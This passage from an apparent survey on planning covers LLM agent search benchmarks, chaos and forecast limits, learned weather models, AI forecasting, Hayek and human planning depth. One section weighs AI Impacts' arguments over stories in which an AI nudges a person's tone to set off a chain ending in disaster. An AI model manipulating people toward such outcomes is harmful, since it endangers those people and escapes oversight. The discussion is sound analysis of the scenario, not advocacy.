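Most of these experiments used small models or models from 2024. Newer reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they act, and they can compare options there without a separate search program. They may also look ahead internally, as some chess and Sokoban networks do.

Newer models can complete much longer tasks. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would take, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put this length at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, though a correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. By May, METR estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, the longest its tasks can reliably measure. Chen and colleagues caution that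 success on benchmark tasks may not carry over to messier real ones.

ARC-AGI-3 tests more directly whether an agent can build a world model. The agent has to discover the rules of interactive environments by acting in them, so at first it has no model to search with. People can solve all of the environments. The April revision of the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the best AI model scored 0.50% when the benchmark appeared in March 2026. In September, the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which is the score comparable with those of other models.

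On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness, which used OpenAI's features for managing the model's context. This supports the survey's point about harnesses, and a large part of the difficulty may be keeping track of what the agent has learned. METR's estimates and the ARC scores don't show how much a model searches.

### Search at equal compute

An agent that searches usually makes many more calls to a language model than one that doesn't, so it might do better because it uses more computation. To plan one step, SimuRA makes 20 proposals and, if they contain five distinct actions, five predictions and 100 judgements. The version without simulation makes one proposal. A version that judged the proposed actions without predicting their results would show whether the predictions matter, but Deng and colleagues' comparison doesn't include one. Holt and colleagues gave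 their agents the same number of real steps, but the agent that searched could simulate up to 84 steps before each real step.

Koh and colleagues came closest to a fair test by comparing tree search with a simpler method that makes several complete attempts at a task and keeps the highest-scoring one. With a budget of five, the two methods use about the same computation. Tree search succeeded on 32% of the 200 tasks at that budget, while the simpler method levelled off at about 30%, even with seven attempts. Both beat the 24.5% success rate of a single attempt, but the difference between them is only about four tasks, which is too small to show that tree search is better. Tree search reached 37% with a budget of 20, so it may make better use of a large budget.

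*GATS* (Williams and Nowicki, 2026) compared two tree searches with the same budget on 100 artificial tasks with dead ends. Its own search, which had the exact rules, solved every task without calling a language model while planning. A search guided by the language model Llama 3.2 solved 92% and needed about 37 calls per task. But the first search also calculated each state's true distance from the goal. A program that always moved to the state closest to the goal solved every task too, so the exact distances were enough without a tree search.

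Khetarpal and colleagues' two planners made about the same number of calls, but both used search. None of these studies compares a recent reasoning model with and without explicit search using the same amount of computation. A fair comparison would let the model without search spend that computation on a longer chain of thought or more attempts.

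## Prediction and planning observed outside games and simulators

A weather service, a finance ministry and a family choosing a house all plan without knowing the exact rules that determine outcomes, and none of them can reset the world to try another option. Even if they knew the rules, small errors in measuring the present could grow until they ruined the forecast. Human affairs are harder still to predict, because people learn, compete and respond to the plan.

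### Chaos and exponential error growth

A system is *chaotic* if small differences between two nearly identical states grow exponentially. Valadão, Aurell and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence*, give the standard formula. If the initial error is $\delta_0$ and errors grow at a rate $\lambda$, the error after time $t$ is about $\delta_0 e^{\lambda t}$. A forecast that can tolerate an error of $\Delta$ therefore stays useful for a time of about

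$$T \approx \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta_0}.$$

If errors double every 1.5 days, making the measurements 1,000 times more accurate extends useful predictions by about 15 days, because the error must double about ten more times to reach the same size. Another 15 days would require measurements a million times more accurate than the original ones. This happens even if the model is exact, because the planner applies the right rules to a slightly wrong starting state.

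In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) calculates that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits one of the table's disks. After 12 bounces, an uncertainty that started at the size of an atom has grown as large as the disks.

### Lorenz's finite limit

The formula allows a forecast of any length if the initial error is small enough. But in 1969, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz claimed that some fluids with many scales of motion can't be predicted beyond a certain time, however good the data.

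The reason is that errors grow faster in small swirls than in large ones. In turbulence, a swirl's turnover time is roughly proportional to its size to the power 2/3. Suppose an error needs about one turnover to spread to swirls twice as large, and the last such stage before the forecast fails takes five days. The stage before it takes 3.1 days, the one before that 2.0, and so on. Measuring ever smaller swirls adds ever shorter stages, and the total never exceeds 13.5 days. The last five stages account for 12.2 of those days.

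Lorenz's simple model limited forecasts to about an hour for individual clouds, a few days for ordinary weather systems and a few weeks for the largest patterns. It isn't certain that the real atmosphere has such a limit. *Quantum Reality, Complex Numbers and the Meteorological Butterfly Effect* points out that a proof either way for the full fluid equations would earn a million-dollar mathematics prize. Leung, Leutbecher and colleagues question the evidence because Lorenz's model assumed two-dimensional turbulence. Durran and Gingrich (2014) suggest that errors in the large-scale flow may often be the limiting factor in regional forecasts. If so, measuring large weather systems better would improve those forecasts more than tracking small swirls.

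Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the familiar two-week limit on weather forecasting to a 1966 estimate based on an early atmospheric model in which errors doubled every five days.

### What learned weather models show

Neural networks trained on about 40 years of past weather now match or beat physics-based models on many measures of accuracy, while using a tiny fraction of the computation. They typically predict the atmosphere 6 to 24 hours ahead and make longer forecasts by rollout. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) states the standard view that no model, neural or physics-based, can make a skilful forecast of a particular day once the initial uncertainty has grown as large as the normal variation in the weather.

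Vonich and Hakim tested the two-week limit with GraphCast, one of these networks. For 732 starting times in 2020, they adjusted the initial state until GraphCast's forecast came as close as possible to the weather that followed. The error at ten days fell by 86% on average. In 61 cases where they matched a longer period, the forecasts remained useful in practice for 27.5 days.

This method can't be used to forecast because it requires knowing the later weather. The adjustments may also have compensated for GraphCast's own mistakes. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting states to another network, Pangu-Weather, the error fell by at most 21%, so much of the original improvement was probably specific to GraphCast.

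There is another reason to doubt that these results show how far ahead the real atmosphere can be predicted. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) made tiny changes to the starting states of several models. Forecasts from physics-based models diverged very quickly at first, as expected from Lorenz's argument, but those from learned models diverged slowly.

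They think the training data explain this. The data leave out small, fast motions, so the network learns the average effect of those motions without the errors they cause. Pangu-Weather comes in four versions with different time steps. Its forecasts were skilful for 9.3 days with 24-hour steps but only 2.0 days with one-hour steps, although the one-hour version's errors grew more like those in a physics-based model. Ordinary compounding error could account for some of that drop, since the one-hour version takes 24 times as many steps.

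Hassanzadeh and colleagues also studied an artificial system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained on every variable at the finest time step predicted the slow variables about seven times less accurately than networks trained on coarse data about the slow variables alone. Small differences between starting states also grew about eight times as fast.

A model that leaves things out can thus give longer useful forecasts, which helps planners. But planners also need to know how the system will respond to their actions. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite work in which learned models with missing variables failed to reproduce the response to an outside influence, and they note that learned weather models predict unprecedented extremes poorly. A model that forecasts the weather very well could therefore still be wrong about the effects of trying to change it.

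### Does chaos limit very intelligent planners?

In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue that chaos limits planning, because planning depends on prediction and imperfect measurements make some predictions about chaotic systems impossible for any intelligence. In those areas, skill can improve only so far, and extra intelligence brings diminishing gains. They accept that averages are often still predictable, such as the usual temperature in July, though in some chaotic systems even the averages change unpredictably.

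AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) discusses stories in which an AI slightly alters a person's tone of voice by saying something, starting a long chain of events that ends in disaster. It argues that a chaotic process somewhere along the chain would make the next event unpredictable. It also argues that neurons can behave chaotically on timescales of less than a second, so even a near-perfect copy of a brain would soon stop matching the original. It accepts that some human behaviour is still easy to predict. For example, a colleague will probably come to work next Tuesday, even though her exact thoughts that day may be unknowable.

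The argument works well against plans that rely on a long sequence of events the planner can't observe or correct, but much less well against a planner that can keep intervening. Commenters on the LessWrong version of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* point out that professional players catch the ball with the flippers, then aim it at a ramp that brings it back. Each shot starts from a known position, so errors from earlier shots don't build up. One commenter says professionals can keep a ball in play for days. Heninger describes the same strategy and correctly sees it as a way of avoiding chaos, but it also means that chaos puts no obvious limit on the score.

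Control can need very little foresight because feedback can stop errors from building up. In the earlier example of a pole balanced on end, the error grew by a fifth at each step and each step added another 1 mm, so the error reached about 190 mm after 20 steps. If a controller removes half of the current error before each step, the error never exceeds 2.5 mm, however long the pole has to stay up. The error stays bounded as long as the controller removes more than a sixth of it each time.

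One LessWrong commenter adds that fast control, good prediction and powerful interventions can partly substitute for one another. Fusion reactors, for example, use fast but fairly simple control systems to manage chaotic plasma. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* gives the example of a double pendulum that stays upright if its base vibrates fast enough. It also objects that the argument from chaos would show that humans can't plan successfully either.

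But feedback helps only if the planner notices an error in time, can correct it, and survives it in the meantime. AI Impacts accepts that people can partly control the weather by seeding clouds, but they would have to adjust their methods every day. Engineers who design a store for nuclear waste can't wait 1,000 years to find out whether it leaks. Replanning also helps a planner's rivals, who can observe its moves and correct for them.

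### Forecasting human affairs

In forecasting tournaments, people give probabilities for events such as a change of government by a certain date, and the organisers score them once the outcomes are known. The best performers are called *superforecasters*. The Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, which found that superforecasters distinguished events that would happen from events that wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as regular forecasters did 60 days ahead.

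Skill therefore made forecasts useful about five times as far ahead. This comparison doesn't show how quickly accuracy falls over several years, the range that matters for many careers and public policies. Tournament questions also need clear answers by a fixed date, while a planner may care about something vaguer, such as whether a reform will make people trust the courts.

AI systems have quickly caught up with human forecasters. In February 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) reported that professional forecasters were still ahead and projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027. In July, an analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute suggested that AI systems had matched superforecasters on its benchmark. On 5 September, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth.

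Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), which appeared shortly before that win, compares such tournament results to exhibition matches. Its author works with Preseen, which builds AI forecasters, so he has no obvious reason to play them down. He thinks AI forecasters' main advantage is how much research they can do, since they can do a week of his work in half an hour. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. They can also base almost every part of a forecast on how often similar things have happened. Their success is therefore weak evidence that they predict events by simulating them step by step.

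Some of the financial results are also less informative than they look. One of Preseen's developers turned \$35 into \$1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, the sixth-best return in the site's history. The best results among many traders usually include a lot of luck, as with the optimizer's curse.

Planners mostly need conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen *if* they take a certain action. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts there expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters.

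A planner can make a bad decision by relying on even an accurate conditional forecast. Suppose companies that hire restructuring consultants usually lose money the following year, because companies in trouble are the ones that hire them. A forecaster who learns that a company has hired consultants should expect a loss. But a manager deciding whether to hire them needs to know what the consultants would change, and she can't learn that from the forecast.

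### Opponents who adapt and people who react to the plan

People can change their behavior in response to forecasts about themselves, whereas weather forecasts don't affect the weather. If traders notice that a share always rises on Mondays, they will buy it on Friday, and the Monday rise will disappear. For this reason, AI Impacts suggests treating markets as *anti-inductive*, meaning that people tend to destroy a pattern once they discover it.

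An opponent can make a good model useless in the same way. Suppose the police can patrol one of two streets each night, and their records show that most burglaries happen on the first. If they always patrol that street, a burglar who notices will move to the second, and they will never catch him. If they toss a coin to choose the street, he has an even chance of avoiding them whichever street he picks, and they don't need to predict where he will go. A planner can also assume the worst reply to each of its moves, as minimax does, but outside a board game it may not know what replies are possible.

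People also change their behaviour without meaning any harm. Suppose 2,000 drivers use the same navigation app. The main road always takes 30 minutes, and a side road takes 10 minutes plus one minute for every 50 drivers on it. The app detects that the side road is empty, predicts a journey of 10 minutes and recommends it to everyone. Its measurement was correct, but when all the drivers act on it, the journey takes 50 minutes. A forecast of 30 minutes on both roads, with 1,000 drivers on each, is the only one that stays true after everyone has seen it.

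To find that forecast, the app needs a model of how drivers respond to its advice. Predicting how people will respond to a new tax is much harder, because they may do things that nobody has tried before. If the government announces the tax in advance, people can start responding before it takes effect.

### Hayek and dispersed knowledge

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in his 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that no central planner could have the information needed to run an economy. Much of that information is about particular times and places, such as which lorry is half empty today or which customer would accept a late delivery. Millions of people each know a little of it, it changes constantly, and some of it is practical know-how that people couldn't write down.

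Hayek's argument implies that nobody can build a world model accurate enough to plan a whole economy, however well they can search. He thought prices solve the problem without such a model. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers use less of it without having to know why.

One reply is that planners don't need every fact. In Hayek's example, a manufacturer can learn what it needs to know about the rest of the tin market from the price alone, so each firm can plan with a small model of its own affairs. This is an economic version of near-decomposability. Computers also collect far more local information than Hayek could have expected, and a retailer can predict how many umbrellas a shop will sell without asking customers why they want them.

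This reply weakens the claim that the information is impossible to collect, but it doesn't solve the problem of incentives. If a ministry allocates steel according to what factories say they need, each factory has a reason to exaggerate, and better computers won't change that. A planner could infer needs from behaviour instead, but the factories would then have a reason to change their behaviour. Hayek's argument is therefore strongest against a single planner that relies on other people's reports, and much weaker against an agent planning its own actions in a part of the economy it can observe.

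### Judging plans by their results

A weather service can check thousands of forecasts a year, so it knows how quickly its accuracy falls as it forecasts further ahead, but a government that reforms pensions sees only one result. If that result is bad, the cause could be a wrong model, a poor choice of goals, a better option that nobody considered, or bad luck. Hamrick and colleagues could separate some of these causes in MuZero by replacing its learned model with the real rules, but a government can't run the same test because nobody has an exact model of a country.

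Comparing many planners doesn't solve this, because nobody assigns planning at random. Companies that plan carefully may do well because they are rich enough to employ good managers. The bias can also go the other way. People plan most carefully when a problem is difficult, so careful plans might fail more often than casual ones. Observation can show that a given amount of foresight is possible, as the tournaments do, but it is much worse at showing whether planning caused a success.

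### How far ahead people plan

Psychologists avoid some of these difficulties by giving people small games and puzzles with known rules. They can then compare each choice with the best available, though they still have to infer what the person was thinking.

Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, used a two-player game on a board of four rows and nine columns. Players take turns placing pieces, and the first to get four in a row wins. The game has about $1.2 \times 10^{16}$ positions in which play can continue, according to *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions*, so nobody can examine them all. But the game is simple enough for researchers to model how people play it.

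Van Opheusden and colleagues fitted a program to the players' moves. The program scores positions using simple features, such as three pieces in a row, and searches the most promising moves first. The researchers estimated how far ahead each player had looked by adjusting how much the program searched. Stronger players looked further ahead, and players looked further when they had more time per move. After hours of practice, players' choices matched those of a program that expanded its search tree 636 times on average. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* equates this with looking about five moves ahead, and proposes that people new to a game rely on much shallower simulation.

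The depth estimate relies on the program describing human thinking well. Players who appear to look ahead may, like the chess network, just be recognising patterns several moves long. *Searching for answers* (Gobet and Waters, 2023) presents the study as a contribution to a long debate about whether expertise comes mainly from recognising patterns or from looking ahead. The study supports a role for looking ahead, but practice may improve both skills, so it doesn't show how much of the experts' advantage comes from deeper search.

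How far ahead people need to plan also varies with the problem. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* describes a phone puzzle in which people draw a path through a grid to collect every gem without visiting any point twice. Always going to the nearest gem solves some puzzles, but in others it leads to a dead end, and the player has to plan for two to eight gems at once. These puzzles let researchers test whether people look further ahead only when they have to.

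### The simplified models people use

People also reduce the work of planning by leaving things out of their mental model. Ho and colleagues tested this with mazes in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (2021). In their theory, an ideal planner with limited attention chooses which obstacles to represent by weighing the quality of the resulting plan against the effort of keeping more obstacles in mind.

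Suppose keeping an obstacle in mind takes as much effort as one extra step. The planner should then include a wall if ignoring it would lead to a six-step detour, and leave out a wall that is nowhere near any sensible route, even if that wall is larger and easier to see. The resulting model would do badly on a test of overall accuracy, but its errors would not affect the planner's decisions.

Ho and colleagues registered their predictions before collecting the data. The theory predicted which obstacles people said they were aware of, which they could remember afterwards, and how confident they were in those memories. It also predicted their behaviour in a task designed to reveal what they attended to while planning. The predictions still held when the researchers controlled for ten other explanations, including some based on perception or on the route people took.

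This is good evidence that people plan with simplified models suited to the task, at least in mazes they can see in full. How they find the right simplification is less clear. With seven obstacles, there are 128 possible sets of obstacles to include in the model. Comparing a plan for each set would take far more effort than planning once with the whole maze, so people must have some easier way to tell which obstacles matter before they know the route.
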